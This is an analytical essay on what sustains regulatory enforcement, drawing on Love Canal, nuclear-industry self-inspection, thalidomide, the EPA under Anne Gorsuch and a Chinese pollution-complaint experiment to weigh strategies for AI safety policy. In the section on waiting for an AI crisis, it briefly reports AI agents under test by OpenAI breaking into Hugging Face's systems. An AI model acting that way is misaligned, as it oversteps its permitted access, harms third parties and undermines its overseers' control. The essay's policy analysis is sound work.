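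*Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) explains how the public can become frightened of a minor danger. People tend to judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of an example, a shortcut psychologists call the availability heuristic. A chemical spill gives them an example. Those who know little about chemicals then take their neighbours' worry as evidence of danger. Others have doubts but keep quiet, or join in, because they don't want to seem callous. Each new expression of alarm puts more examples into conversation and the news, which makes the danger seem more likely. Sceptics hear fewer people agree with them, and some change their minds.

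Suppose one of ten neighbours becomes alarmed after reading a test report. The second joins when she sees one alarmed person, the third when he sees two, and so on until all ten are alarmed, though only one has looked at any evidence. If the second neighbour had needed to see two alarmed people, the alarm would have stopped at one. The size of the outcry depends on who listens to whom, and may reveal little about the size of the danger. Kuran and Sunstein note that the same process can also lead a whole society to ignore a grave risk.

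Their main case is Love Canal. Between 1942 and 1953, the Hooker Chemical Company put more than 21,000 tons of chemical waste in an abandoned canal at Niagara Falls, New York. A neighbourhood of more than 200 houses later grew around it, and the canal overflowed in 1976. Tests found low levels of carcinogens in nearby basements, but the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reported that these levels were not threatening. In 1978, a resident named Lois Gibbs read frightening stories in the local paper and began going door to door. Within months, the state declared a health emergency, and Governor Hugh Carey, who was in a close race for re-election, agreed to relocate 239 families.

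Scientists soon began to suggest that officials had overstated the danger, but anyone who questioned the alarming studies risked being accused of joining a cover-up. In May 1980, residents held two EPA officials hostage. The next day, President Jimmy Carter ordered the relocation of another 700 families. Later that year Congress passed the Superfund law, which provided $1.6 billion over five years to clean up waste sites. By 1994, Congress had allocated $13.6 billion.

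Kuran and Sunstein conclude that nobody had proved Love Canal was a significant risk to anyone, and cite follow-up studies that found no abnormal health trends. The evidence has since become less clear. Austin and colleagues (2011) found about 40 per cent more premature births than expected among children born there before the evacuation, although the margin of error nearly included no effect. The residents may have been right that the site was dangerous, even if they exaggerated the danger.

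Public pressure over Love Canal moved a governor, a president and Congress, and it helped produce a law that gave the EPA strong powers to make polluters pay, so the case is also poor evidence that such pressure fails to move officials. It does raise doubts about whether officials spent the money on the right problem. Kuran and Sunstein cite an estimate that the American government could save 60,000 more lives a year at no extra cost if it spent its safety money better. That figure covers all federal risk regulation, and scares are only one possible reason for the waste.

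They propose a congressional committee to rank risks, more peer review and cost-benefit analysis, and a public website with reliable information about dangers. These measures, they argue, would slow the response to a scare and leave regulators freer to deal with serious risks that the public ignores. They accept that campaigns often do good by overcoming apathy about a neglected problem, so their position is compatible with the claim that public pressure helps. But they want officials to check the facts before giving in to pressure.

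### Nuclear operators inspect one another

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is the best-known example of strict inspection out of public view. American electricity companies founded it in 1979, a few months after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), a study of INPO by the political scientist Joseph Rees, takes its title from the industry's belief that another serious accident at any plant could end nuclear power everywhere. Every company therefore had a reason to care how the worst one ran its reactors.

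INPO sends a team, including engineers on loan from other companies, to each plant for about two weeks. The team watches the staff at work, grades the plant and reports to the company's chief executive. The chief executives meet once a year, and those whose plants got poor grades have to face their peers. Bad grades can also raise a plant's insurance premiums. INPO keeps its reports confidential, partly so that staff will speak frankly, and the public has no role in the process.

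Safety improved in the years that followed. A typical American reactor had about seven automatic emergency shutdowns a year in 1980 and fewer than two a year by 1990. INPO doesn't deserve all the credit, because the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also tightened its rules in this period. Rees's account of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania also shows how much INPO depended on the NRC. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years with little effect. In 1987, the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the company's directors a scathing assessment, and the top executives left the following year.

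INPO was founded only after the frightening accident at Three Mile Island, which set off large protests and led the NRC to suspend new operating licences. A presidential commission called for fundamental changes, and the companies had good reason to expect harsher regulation if they did nothing. These pressures explain INPO's founding better than its survival, because its inspectors kept visiting plants long after most people had stopped thinking about the accident. Routine enforcement can evidently continue without public attention if the companies still fear another accident and a regulator can close their plants.

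AI developers meet only some of those conditions. There are few developers, and a disaster at one might bring stricter rules for all. But they compete for the same customers and guard their methods closely, whereas American electricity companies in the 1980s mostly served separate regions and so lost few customers by showing each other their faults. The three state laws also give no regulator the power to close a developer down.

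### The argument against an AI safety movement

Anton Leicht, a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, has made the most sustained case against mobilising the public over AI safety. In *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* (2024), he argues that the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022 opened a "policy window", a period when new laws become politically possible, and that safety advocates used it badly. In his account, they pushed for binding rules on dangers that had not yet appeared, so companies felt the costs at once while the public could see no benefit. Warnings about AI-designed pathogens went beyond the evidence and damaged the advocates' credibility. In California, opponents of SB 1047 learned to work together while fighting the bill.

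Leicht thinks advocates should have concentrated on building government bodies such as the AI safety institutes, which test models and advise officials. These bodies gained expertise and made few enemies. Their recommendations would carry weight when the dangers became more concrete.

By his own account, such bodies attract hostility mainly when governments ask them to carry out controversial rules, so their popularity is weak evidence that they could make a company obey. California still enacted the narrower SB 53, so the early fight did not prevent later legislation.

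Leicht argues in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* that a popular movement needs a simple demand that stays the same, but useful AI policy changes as the technology does. If people had joined a movement to stop AI at the level of GPT-4, a model OpenAI released in 2023, its demand would now be unworkable. Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to speed limits because everyone could see whether fewer people were dying, but nobody can see whether the chance of an AI catastrophe has fallen. He expects a movement without a visible measure of progress to drift towards grievances that are easier to campaign on, such as lost jobs or the power of technology companies.

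He also thinks that organising public support can make it less persuasive. Lawmakers pay attention to a few thousand callers because they take them as a sign of what many more voters think. If lawmakers learn that wealthy donors organised the calls, they may dismiss all the callers, including those who acted on their own. His example is the Senate's rejection of the moratorium on state AI laws, where he believes the opposition convinced senators because it looked genuine. Extreme protesters could also discredit the experts who negotiate with officials in private.

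The Senate vote fits awkwardly with a case for leaving policy to experts, because lawmakers were responding to the public. Leicht objects to support that campaigners manufacture, and prefers narrow groups that speak for particular people. He praises Encode, a youth organisation that has worked on laws against child sexual abuse material. The groups he prefers are similar to the small, well-informed watchdogs that Ayres and Braithwaite had in mind.

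Campaigners dispute his view of the public. In Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, a group that studies protest, argues that technical experts underestimate how well ordinary people can follow a complicated subject. She also points to Insulate Britain, whose members blocked major roads to demand better home insulation. The public disliked the protests, but Rogers says they made insulation a prominent issue and so helped more moderate groups win policy changes. She accepts that violence can taint a whole movement. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* suggests that a broader base of support may be the only way for the field to get what it wants.

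### If AI becomes a party issue

Both sides of that argument fear that AI safety will become attached to one political party. Felix De Simone, an organiser at the campaign group PauseAI US, told Transformer that climate change had become polarised in the United States and that AI campaigners had to avoid the same outcome "at all costs". Enforcement could suffer even if the laws survived, because an attorney general who regards AI rules as the other party's project can stop opening cases.

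In *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics*, Leicht (2026) describes how public attention could block a federal AI law. Writing in January, he forecast a brief chance to pass one after the November 2026 midterm elections, when more members of Congress would want something to show on AI. He expected that chance to end around late 2027, as the presidential primaries began. Primary candidates need issues that set them apart from their rivals, and a compromise between the parties takes such an issue away, so more public interest in AI would then make a law less likely.

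Campaigns to pause AI development raise the same problem. De Simone says a pause is popular with the American public. According to the reply *Contra Leicht on AI pauses*, Leicht believes a pause will appeal only to the radical wings of the two parties and not to politicians in the centre. Both could be right if many Americans support a pause but few consider it a priority.

*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* reports tests of competing political messages about AI's economic effects in several countries. The messages shifted people's views on policy in the expected direction, but made them less likely to take political action or sign extreme petitions. If messages about safety have the same effect, campaigning is less likely to start a bitter party fight, but also less likely to produce a mass movement. The study dealt with jobs and automation, though, and people may react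 differently to a threat to their lives.

### Attention after a disaster

An older line of research makes both regulators and campaigners look less important. The economist Anthony Downs's "Up and Down with Ecology" (1972) describes an "issue-attention cycle". In the pre-problem stage, conditions are bad and experts may be worried, but the public has hardly noticed. Then a dramatic event alarms people, and they enthusiastically believe that society can fix the problem quickly. In the third stage, they realise what a solution would cost and that some of them benefit from the way things are. They gradually lose interest as they become discouraged or bored, and another issue takes its place. In the post-problem stage, the subject gets only occasional bursts of attention.

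Legislatures tend to pass laws while public enthusiasm is high, so much of the enforcement falls in the later stages of public attention. This seems to support campaigners who say that interest has to last beyond the passage of a law. But Downs added that the agencies and programmes people create during the enthusiasm usually survive it and continue to have some effect. An accident could therefore lead to lasting enforcement by prompting people to create an institution, as Three Mile Island did with INPO. Downs described how attention moves but did not measure how well those agencies performed after it had gone.

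He also thought an issue was more likely to fade if it hurt a minority, arose from arrangements that benefit most people or a powerful few, and was not exciting in itself. AI safety fits the second condition well, since many people use AI products. It fits the others less well, because a catastrophe could affect everyone and the subject makes good television.

In *After Disaster* (1997), the political scientist Thomas Birkland examined the events that start the cycle. He defined a focusing event as a sudden, fairly rare event that causes harm or points to greater future harm, affects a particular place or group, and becomes known to the public and policymakers at almost the same time. The industry therefore has no time to keep the problem quiet.

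Birkland compared hurricanes, earthquakes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and found that some led to much more change than others. Congress had argued about liability for oil spills for more than a decade before the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in March 1989, and it passed the Oil Pollution Act in August 1990. An organised community of scientists and engineers could respond to each earthquake with proposals, but there was no comparable group for hurricanes. Congress argued a great deal about Three Mile Island but passed little legislation, because the nuclear industry and its critics were already locked in conflict.

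These differences suggest that an accident is rarely enough by itself. It helps if somebody has prepared a proposal and can organise people around it, so Birkland's work also supports a modest version of the case for mobilisation. But his evidence mainly concerns what Congress discussed and passed, and an agency enforcing existing rules could respond to the same disaster very differently.

### Thalidomide and the 1962 drug law

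In December 1959, Senator Estes Kefauver of Tennessee opened hearings on prescription drug prices. In 1961, he introduced a bill that would have made companies prove that their drugs worked and share their patents with competitors after three years. The companies opposed it. In June 1962, aides to other senators met Kennedy administration officials without telling Kefauver and agreed to a much weaker version. He denounced it on the Senate floor but had little prospect of restoring his bill.

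In September 1960, Frances Kelsey, a new medical officer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), received an application to sell a sedative called thalidomide. Under the law of the time, a company could sell a new drug after 60 days unless the FDA objected. Kelsey found the safety data inadequate and asked for more. Each time the company, William S. Merrell, resubmitted its application, she found it incomplete and the 60 days started again. Merrell contacted her and her superiors dozens of times to press for approval. In late 1961, doctors in Germany and Australia linked the drug to severe birth defects, and Merrell withdrew its application in March 1962.

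Hardly anyone outside the agency knew what Kelsey had done. Kefauver's staff told Morton Mintz, a reporter at *The Washington Post*. His story, on the front page on 15 July 1962, presented Kelsey as a heroine who had kept a dangerous drug off the American market. Newspapers across the country repeated the story and printed photographs of children born without arms or legs. Kennedy now called for a stronger law. The Senate passed one by 78 votes to 0 on 23 August, and Kennedy signed it on 10 October, less than three months after Mintz's story.

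The new law required companies to show that a drug was effective as well as safe, and it ended the rule that let a drug go on sale if the FDA did not object in time. People who think accidents drive enforcement can point to how quickly this change came after more than two years of hearings. They can also point out that the effectiveness requirement would not have kept thalidomide off the market, because the drug worked well as a sedative. Congress adopted that requirement because Kefauver had already written it. It did not adopt his plan for sharing patents, which had even less to do with birth defects.

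But the harm alone did not produce the law. Doctors had identified the danger in November 1961, and American publications had reported on it by the following spring, yet Kefauver's opponents still gutted his bill in June. The change came after a front-page story told readers about the country's narrow escape and an American official they could admire. Journalism and its audience therefore played a larger role than an explanation based on the disaster alone allows.

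Kelsey's refusal is a better example for people who trust experts. She held out against Merrell, a determined company, for a year and a half while the public took no interest, which is strong evidence that enforcement can happen without a mobilised public. But she had an unusual advantage, because Merrell needed her agency's consent and every delay worked in her favour. For an attorney general enforcing SB 53, delay favours the developer, who can release a model without asking anyone.

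Kelsey could keep thalidomide off the market, but the law let companies give unapproved drugs to doctors for testing. Merrell had distributed thalidomide to more than a thousand doctors this way. About 20,000 Americans took it, and the FDA later identified 17 children in the United States with birth defects linked to the drug. Controlling such testing required a new law and new rules.

### Waiting for an AI crisis

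In 2026, AI safety advocates argued on internet forums about whether they needed an AI crisis. Several called such an event a "warning shot", an incident that alerts people to a greater danger while there is still time to act. Some thought officials would accept the burden of regulation only after they had felt the harm, as they had after thalidomide. They wanted campaigners to publicise the incidents that would worry even a sceptic with no technical knowledge.

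In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Some contributors thought the incident made little impression on the public because it looked like a problem between two technology companies. They argued that the demand for regulation would have been much greater if the agents had disrupted a hospital or an airport.

*Warning shots* rejects the hope for a harmful event as "grim" and unnecessary. In its view, people would care if they understood what was happening, so the problem is a lack of attention. Less harmful incidents such as the Hugging Face attack could draw that attention, as could public statements by experts or the loss of jobs to AI. *Best practices already exist* also argues against waiting. It cites Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, as saying that the companies lack the appetite to adopt 40 fairly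 easy measures. It adds that proper incident reporting would help show when existing safety methods begin to fail. On that argument, some enforcement has to come before a crisis for anyone to recognise the early signs.

Others accept that shocks move governments and ask which kinds do so. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* uses the example of Sputnik, the satellite the Soviet Union launched in 1957. Within a year, Congress passed a law that put large sums into American education. The launch killed nobody, but it made people see the importance of facts that were already available. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* suggests that an effective warning has to surprise people, happen quickly, make a strong impression and come early enough for them to respond. An ambiguous incident may fail to meet several of these conditions, and *Preparing for a warning shot* says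 that almost nobody is preparing for ambiguous incidents.

Leicht, in *Against Wake-Up Calls*, thinks the strategy is fragile. Near misses rarely make national headlines, and people may not recognise serious harm as an AI problem, because a power cut caused by AI-assisted hackers looks much like any other cyberattack. By the time investigators discover what role AI played, the public may have lost interest. He points out that serious debate about whether Covid-19 came from a laboratory began only years after the pandemic did. If the first event to shock the public is a faked video that causes a stock market panic, politicians may write rules for faked videos and consider the matter settled.

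His objections apply directly to enforcement. Because state incident reports are confidential, an accident can start Downs's cycle only if people learn about it some other way. Somebody also has to show, while the public still cares, that AI was responsible. Leicht recommends investing in such investigations, which need skilled staff in place before an accident. A strategy of waiting for disasters therefore depends on some of the expertise that Breyer wanted to build.

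The participants come closest to agreeing on the need to prepare. Whittlestone's *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested* notes that interest can fall quickly even when the problem remains unsolved. Governments held an "AI Safety Summit" in 2023, but by early 2025 the series had become an "AI Action Summit", where the American vice-president, JD Vance, said he had not come to talk about AI safety. She recommends writing detailed proposals for when interest returns, while making progress on whatever current governments will support. Lawfare similarly argues for hiring technical staff and building resilience in advance. It warns that an unprepared government may have to choose between a crackdown and accepting a dangerous model.

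### What the three accounts disagree about

People who think a mobilised public, expert institutions or accidents drive enforcement would all expect public pressure to matter sometimes. They make different predictions about what happens without it and what it leads to.

| Point in dispute | Mobilised public | Expert institutions | Accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do regulators weaken when nobody is watching? | Yes, because companies keep up the pressure | Not if they have secure budgets and strong powers | Usually, until the next disaster |
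| Does exposing a breach work without an audience? | Rarely | Yes, if officials or other companies can act on it | Only if the harm is already visible |
| Do investors and constituents add force of their own? | Yes, each can press where officials hesitate | Some, but they may distract the agency | Little, since they react to the same events |
| Does pressure reach the right dangers? | Often, if informed groups lead it | Often not, because fear spreads by imitation | It follows the last disaster |

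Researchers would need to track inspections and penalties after public attention fades, and account for changes in the agency's budget, to find out whether regulators weaken when they are not being watched. A fall in penalties would not by itself show weaker enforcement, because companies may have started to comply. The cases of INPO and Kelsey show that strong enforcement can happen in private, but not how often it does.

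A newspaper report reaches officials and voters on the same morning, so it is hard to tell whether officials are responding to the information or to the public's knowledge of it. The best evidence would come from cases where officials learned of a breach well before the public did. If they acted promptly, the information was enough, but if they waited for the headlines, as Kennedy's administration did over drug safety, public attention probably mattered.

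The effect of shareholders and constituents is also hard to isolate, because a serious incident may prompt them and the attorney general to act in the same week. Their independent effect would be clearer in cases where they won an audit or an investigation without a recent incident.

Even if public pressure turns out to be powerful, there is still a dispute about whether it targets the right dangers. Critics of the outcry over the Ford Pinto, a 1970s car notorious for catching fire, say it singled out a vehicle no more dangerous than its rivals. But a regulator that ignores the public can also choose badly, and fewer people will be able to notice. The fair comparison is between the dangers a mobilised public picks and those that agencies, with their actual budgets and loyalties, pick when left alone.

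## What public attention did to regulators in other industries

In the early 1980s the American government cut back enforcement of its pollution laws, then restored it after a scandal. Political scientists later reconstructed the episode month by month, so it is a better test than most of whether a regulator weakens without outside pressure and recovers when the pressure returns. The episode alone can't settle that question, because the press, Congress and the agency's own staff all acted at about the same time. An experiment on polluting factories in China separates public attention from these other influences. Research on drug regulation suggests that attention can make a regulator more lenient as well as stricter.

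### The EPA under Anne Gorsuch

Anne Gorsuch, a conservative state legislator from Colorado, took charge of the EPA in May 1981, four months after Ronald Reagan became president. Congress had recently given the agency more work, but Gorsuch and the White House cut its budget and staff, according to Bunk, a website that republishes writing about history. *Profiles in Scourges*, an opinion column in The Daily Climate, puts the cuts at 22 per cent of the budget and nearly 20 per cent of the staff in less than two years.

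Gorsuch also broke up the Office of Enforcement at headquarters, which had handled cases for every pollution programme, according to a later review by GAO, the auditing arm of Congress. *EPA Under Siege*, by EDGI, a network of researchers who track environmental agencies, counts this among the main parts of the administration's attack on the agency. By April 1982 the chief enforcement counsel, William Sullivan, was publicly supporting more lawsuits against polluters. Gorsuch took away his independent powers and made him seek the general counsel's approval, The Christian Science Monitor reported in *EPA strips chief of enforcement power* (1982). A spokesman said the change would improve enforcement, while critics expected fewer lawsuits.

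The EPA usually needs the Justice Department to take a polluter to court, so the number of cases it refers there is a rough measure of its enforcement effort. Leif Fredrickson and colleagues (2018), in *History of US Presidential Assaults on Modern Environmental Health Protection*, report that these referrals fell by 69 per cent in the administration's first year, while the cases that regional offices sent to headquarters fell by 79 per cent. The agency also withdrew 43 cases it had already referred.

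Gorsuch defended her record by calling the old approach "bean counting", because it measured success by the number of enforcement actions rather than by what they achieved. The agency said it had withdrawn the 43 cases to concentrate on the cases that mattered most to the environment. GAO's *Impact of Budget Reductions on EPA Programs* (1982) found no evidence of another motive and no obvious impropriety, although some files contained no documents explaining the decision. One large case can do more good than ten small ones, but better selection is unlikely to explain a fall of more than two thirds in a year, particularly when the regional offices were also sending up far fewer cases to select from.

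Referrals measure what the agency did and may not reflect how companies behaved. Legal Planet's *What Happened to EPA Enforcement* (2025) points out that air pollution continued to fall during a later, longer decline in EPA enforcement. This was partly because some manufacturing had moved to China and cheap gas had replaced coal, but companies also obeyed the law for reasons other than fear of an EPA lawsuit.

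Opposition to Gorsuch grew for nearly two years before it forced her out. The Sierra Club, one of the largest environmental groups, almost doubled its membership between 1980 and 1983. In March 1982 it joined nine other organisations in publishing Friends of the Earth's *Indictment* (1982), which listed "decreasing enforcement" among its charges against the administration. Some EPA employees, including the hazardous-waste specialist Hugh Kaufman, told reporters and congressional staff what was happening inside the agency.

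In the autumn of 1982, House subcommittees investigating whether officials had mishandled the Superfund toxic-waste programme demanded its enforcement files. On Reagan's instructions, Gorsuch withheld some of them, claiming executive privilege, the president's right to keep certain documents from Congress. In December the House voted 259 to 105 to hold her in contempt. In February 1983, Reagan dismissed Rita Lavelle, who ran the programme, and a jury later convicted her of perjury. That month the government also offered to buy out Times Beach, a Missouri town contaminated with dioxin, and toxic waste became a regular story on the evening news. Gorsuch resigned in March and, according to Bunk, her staff bought eight cases of champagne to celebrate.

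Reagan replaced her with William Ruckelshaus, who had been the EPA's first administrator. In January 1984 Ruckelshaus told the agency's enforcement officials that it needed a firm programme (*Discharging Enforcement Responsibilities*, EPA Journal, 1984). An Environmental Law Reporter review of that year's cases (1985) described "renewed vitality" in Clean Air Act enforcement.

### Who brought enforcement back?

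B. Dan Wood's *Principals, Bureaucrats, and Responsiveness in Clean Air Enforcements* (1988) measured how vigorously the EPA enforced air pollution law between 1977 and 1985. It concluded that elected politicians have limited influence over an agency with substantial resources and staff eager to use them. Such an agency can even do the opposite of what those politicians want. Wikisum's *Wood*, a student summary, describes the sequence of events in more detail, though the person who archived it can't vouch for its accuracy.

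| Date | What changed | The EPA's clean-air enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| January 1981 | Reagan took office | Rose at once and stayed high for several months |
| October 1981 | Budget cuts began | Fell |
| March 1983 | Gorsuch resigned | Returned at once to its 1980 level, then rose further |

*Sequence as Wikisum gives it.*

The early rise apparently happened because officials hurried to do as much as they could before the new appointees stopped them. Yet referrals to the Justice Department collapsed in the same year. The most likely explanation for the difference is that the two measures cover different kinds of work. Wood counted monitoring and actions against violators in the air programme, much of which career staff could carry out themselves, while referrals had to pass through Gorsuch's headquarters. If so, political appointees could stop the lawsuits quickly but needed the budget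 cuts to slow the routine work.

On this account, air enforcement had already returned to its 1980 level by the time Ruckelshaus took over in May 1983. The speed of this recovery suggests that the staff had wanted to enforce the law all along, and that public anger and the congressional investigations did more to remove an obstacle than to create a will to act. However, Golden (2000), in *What Motivates Bureaucrats*, studied how career officials at the EPA and other agencies responded to Reagan's appointees and found that cooperation was more common than defiance.

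Congress's part is harder to judge. Its investigations concerned the Superfund files, but air enforcement also recovered, and according to Wikisum the main congressional interventions did not predict the large shifts in the EPA's activity. Wood and Waterman (1991), in *The Dynamics of Political Control of the Bureaucracy*, studied seven agencies in the late Carter and early Reagan years and found that all of them responded to political control. Appointments had the most effect, and budgets, legislation, reorganisations and signals from Congress had less. But Congress played a large part in the most important change of appointment at the EPA, since Gorsuch might well have stayed without the contempt vote and the investigations.

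The public's contribution is even harder to isolate, because there is no monthly measure of public anger to compare with Wood's figures. Public concern made the investigations worth pursuing for members of Congress and made Gorsuch a liability for a president who faced re-election in 1984. But the House also had its own reason to fight, since an official had refused to hand over documents it demanded. Environmental groups had campaigned loudly for a year or more before enforcement recovered, so their campaign alone was not sufficient.

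Enforcement did not recover after a later scandal at the same agency. Scott Pruitt, President Trump's first EPA administrator, resigned in July 2018 after months of damaging press stories about his spending and ethics. His deputy, Andrew Wheeler, succeeded him and kept broadly the same policies. EDGI's *Sheep in the Closet* reports that, around that time, staff and recent retirees said enforcement was sharply down in most or all programmes. According to Legal Planet, the agency made about 8,200 inspections a year before the pandemic and 8,500 in 2024, still far fewer than a decade earlier. Hostile publicity helped to force out an administrator in both cases, but enforcement recovered only in 1983, when the president chose a successor who wanted it.

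### A randomised test in China

China requires its largest industrial polluters to run monitors that record their emissions every hour, and provincial websites publish the readings, so anyone can see when a plant breaks its limit. *Does the Squeaky Wheel Get More Grease?* (Buntaine, Greenstone and colleagues, 2022) used these data in an eight-month experiment on all 24,620 plants in the system, which produced more than three quarters of the country's industrial emissions. In 2019, about a third of the plants broke a limit at least once.

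The researchers randomly assigned each plant to one of three groups before they started in May 2020. Every day, graduate students who didn't know the assignments checked which plants had really broken the rules and threw out false readings, such as those from plants that had stopped production. What happened next depended on the violator's group:

- For one seventh of the plants, the control group, nobody in the project complained.
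- For five sevenths, a volunteer from an environmental group complained privately, by a direct message, a government website or a hotline to the local regulator, or by phoning the plant.
- For the remaining seventh, a volunteer posted the complaint on Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to Twitter, and tagged the local regulator's account.

The public and private complaints used almost the same words. Each plant was randomly assigned one kind, so a difference between the groups should reflect the publicity rather than the seriousness of the violation or the strength of the argument.

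On a typical day, about 9 of every 1,000 control plants were breaking a limit. Private complaints reduced that to about 7, a fall of 24 per cent. Public complaints reduced it to fewer than 4, a fall of 62 per cent. Public complaints also lowered the concentration of sulphur dioxide in the plants' emissions by 12.2 per cent, and a standard measure of water pollution by 3.7 per cent. The effects of private complaints on emissions were too small to distinguish from chance.

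Nearly all the improvement came from plants that had broken the rules in the weeks before the experiment. Most large plants already owned the equipment needed to comply but sometimes switched it off to save energy. Once they switched it back on, their emissions often fell far below the limit.

Buntaine and colleagues also tested whether regulators responded to the visibility of the posts. They paid a promotion company to add about ten likes and shares to each of half the posts. The others averaged fewer than one. Regulators replied to 15.5 per cent of the ordinary posts, and the reply rate was about 6 percentage points higher for the promoted ones. The chance that they would document an on-site inspection or audit rose by more than 60 per cent.

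Other kinds of pressure made no measurable difference. Regulators did no more than usual when volunteers threatened, in private messages, to take the matter to higher officials. Threatening to contact local newspapers had no measurable effect either, although that estimate is imprecise. The public posts did not lead other citizens to file more complaints. In a separate analysis of ordinary complaints, several private complaints about the same violation achieved no more than a single complaint did.

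Local officials had given the researchers a likely reason before the experiment began. They said their main aim was to prevent unrest, because several directors of local environmental bureaus had lost their jobs over unrest about pollution. They therefore watched social media and tried to settle grievances before they spread. Even a post with only ten likes might spread in a way that a private message can't. In the published version of the paper, in the *American Economic Review*, Buntaine, Greenstone and colleagues (2024) conclude that public complaints appear to shift regulators' attention from economic growth towards avoiding unrest.

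The officials said they feared a future outcry, and they worked harder when the researchers made one look slightly more likely. This gives some support to the reply that officials who enforce a rule while the public is quiet may fear a future outcry.

To check whether complaints simply moved inspectors from one plant to another, the researchers assigned 95 per cent of plants to the complaint groups in some cities and 70 per cent in others. If inspectors had neglected the control plants to deal with complaints, those plants should have polluted more in the 95 per cent cities, but they did not. The air in those cities contained about 3.5 per cent less sulphur dioxide than the air in the others, though this estimate is only just distinguishable from chance.

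Buntaine and colleagues conclude that China's standards are not strictly enforced mostly because of a lack of pressure from below, and that limited capacity is an unlikely cause. Their experiment can't fully support this conclusion, because it varied the complaints but not the capacity, which was already high. The government had installed the monitors, local bureaus had inspectors, and most plants owned the equipment. Public pressure might have done much less in a country where the office receiving complaints had no inspectors to send.

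American evidence suggests that public pressure may also affect whether officials record violations. Konisky and Reenock, political scientists who studied state officers enforcing the Clean Air Act, argue that an officer's incentive to report a violation depends partly on how well the surrounding community has organised. They found that officers were more likely to miss violations in some communities than in others. Organised communities may differ from the rest in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than an experiment would provide.

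### How much carries over to AI developers

Nobody could repeat the Chinese experiment on frontier developers, because there are only a handful of them. The greater difficulty in applying its result is that the volunteers could see every violation by comparing a plant's reading with a published limit. The American AI laws set few such limits, and the worst breaches would happen inside the company.

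But some duties are nearly as visible as a smokestack reading. When a large developer in California releases a model, a volunteer can check whether it has published the required transparency report and complain publicly to the Attorney General if it hasn't. But she can't tell whether the company ran the tests the report describes. So publicity should work best at getting developers to publish, and it may have little effect on whether the documents are true. It would help enforce more duties if more evidence were public, for example if states named the developers that had reported incidents.

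The Chinese plants could also comply cheaply by turning on machines they already owned. An AI developer that had to postpone a major model to finish a safety test could lose customers and revenue, so it would have more reason to fight a regulator that insisted. One more complaint about an AI company may also have less effect, because newspapers already write about the leading ones every day, whereas hardly anyone outside its district had heard of the average Chinese plant.

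Private complaints were less effective than public ones, but a reduction of about a quarter is still substantial for a message that only the regulator or the company can read. California's confidential portal for reporting AI incidents might have a similar effect, but only if officials follow up the reports. The law lets them ignore reports from the public.

The EPA's experience also depended on skilled staff, which the new AI offices don't yet have. When Gorsuch left, thousands of experienced employees could return to work they already knew how to do. If a state neglects its AI law for several years, a scandal may bring in a new attorney general who wants to enforce it but has almost no one to do the work.

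### When attention speeds up the regulator

The pace of enforcement at the FDA, the American drug regulator, appears to depend on the tone of press coverage as well as the amount. In *The Effect of Salient Reputational Threats on the Pace of FDA Enforcement*, Maor and Sulitzeanu-Kenan (2013) measured how long two of the agency's drug divisions took to reach decisions on warning letters, which formally notify a company that it has broken the rules and must correct the problem. The divisions decided faster when coverage of the FDA's consumer-protection work became more critical and more slowly when it became more favourable. The effect depended on how prominent the coverage was.

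Nearly all the criticism concerned too little enforcement, so the divisions could answer it by acting sooner. The slowdown after good coverage matters to campaigners because praising a regulator may reduce the pressure on it. However, the coverage was not randomly assigned, so bad press might have coincided with more blatant violations, which are quicker to decide, and warning letters sent faster are not necessarily better.

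The political scientist Daniel Carpenter found that attention can have a different effect on another part of the FDA's work, its drug reviews. "Groups, the Media, Agency Waiting Costs, and FDA Drug Approval" (2002) examined how long the agency took to review 450 drugs between 1977 and 2000. The agency approved a drug faster if the disease it treated got more media coverage, and also if a rich organisation represented the patients.

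Carpenter explains this as a decision about when to stop reviewing. The FDA learns more about whether a drug is safe and effective with each month of review, but it usually learns less in the later months than in the earlier ones. Each month of delay also draws complaints from patients and the companies that make the drug. The agency stops when the complaints from another month would outweigh what it would learn.

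Suppose the first month of review is worth 10 units to the agency, the second 9, the third 8, and so on. If each month of delay harms the agency by 1.5 units, it continues for nine months, because the ninth is worth 2 units and the tenth only 1. If newspapers then start to write about people who are dying of the disease, and the harm rises to 4.5 units a month, the agency stops after six months, even though it has learned nothing new about the drug that would justify an earlier decision.

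In October 1988, about a thousand AIDS activists protested outside the FDA's headquarters to press it to approve treatments faster. Later that month, the agency issued rules, which it had already been preparing, to speed up the review of drugs for life-threatening diseases. Many of the activists expected to die before the normal process ended, so it was reasonable for them to want to accept more risk. Faster approval is lenient in the sense that the agency accepts less evidence, but it may also be the right decision for a fatal disease with no treatment.

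The two FDA findings are compatible if officials respond to whichever victims the public can see. The agency looks lax when a drug on the market harms people, and slow when patients are waiting for a new drug. Frances Kelsey held up thalidomide in 1961, when hardly anyone in the United States was asking for it. If newspapers had been full of patients desperate for the drug, she might have found it harder to keep sending the application back.

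An attorney general who tries to delay an AI model's release could face the same problem. It would be easy to find the businesses and patients waiting for the model but hard to find the people it might have harmed, so public attention would strengthen the case for releasing it.

### Necessary or helpful?

The claim that mobilisation is necessary does not fit this evidence well. EPA staff increased air enforcement in early 1981 although the incoming administration opposed it, and kept it up for months before the budget cuts. In the Chinese control group, where the project's volunteers filed no complaints, about 99 per cent of plants complied on any given day. But other citizens could still complain about those plants, and local officials still worried about unrest, so the control group does not show how plants behave when the public is indifferent.

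A weaker version of the claim that enforcement requires a mobilised public still holds. The EPA's staff could not hold out indefinitely once politicians cut their budget, and it took a public scandal to remove the administrator who had restrained them. Committed staff may make up for a lack of outside pressure for a time, but a determined government can wear them down. Neither the EPA studies nor the experiment shows how long a well-funded agency would stay strict if the public lost interest for good.

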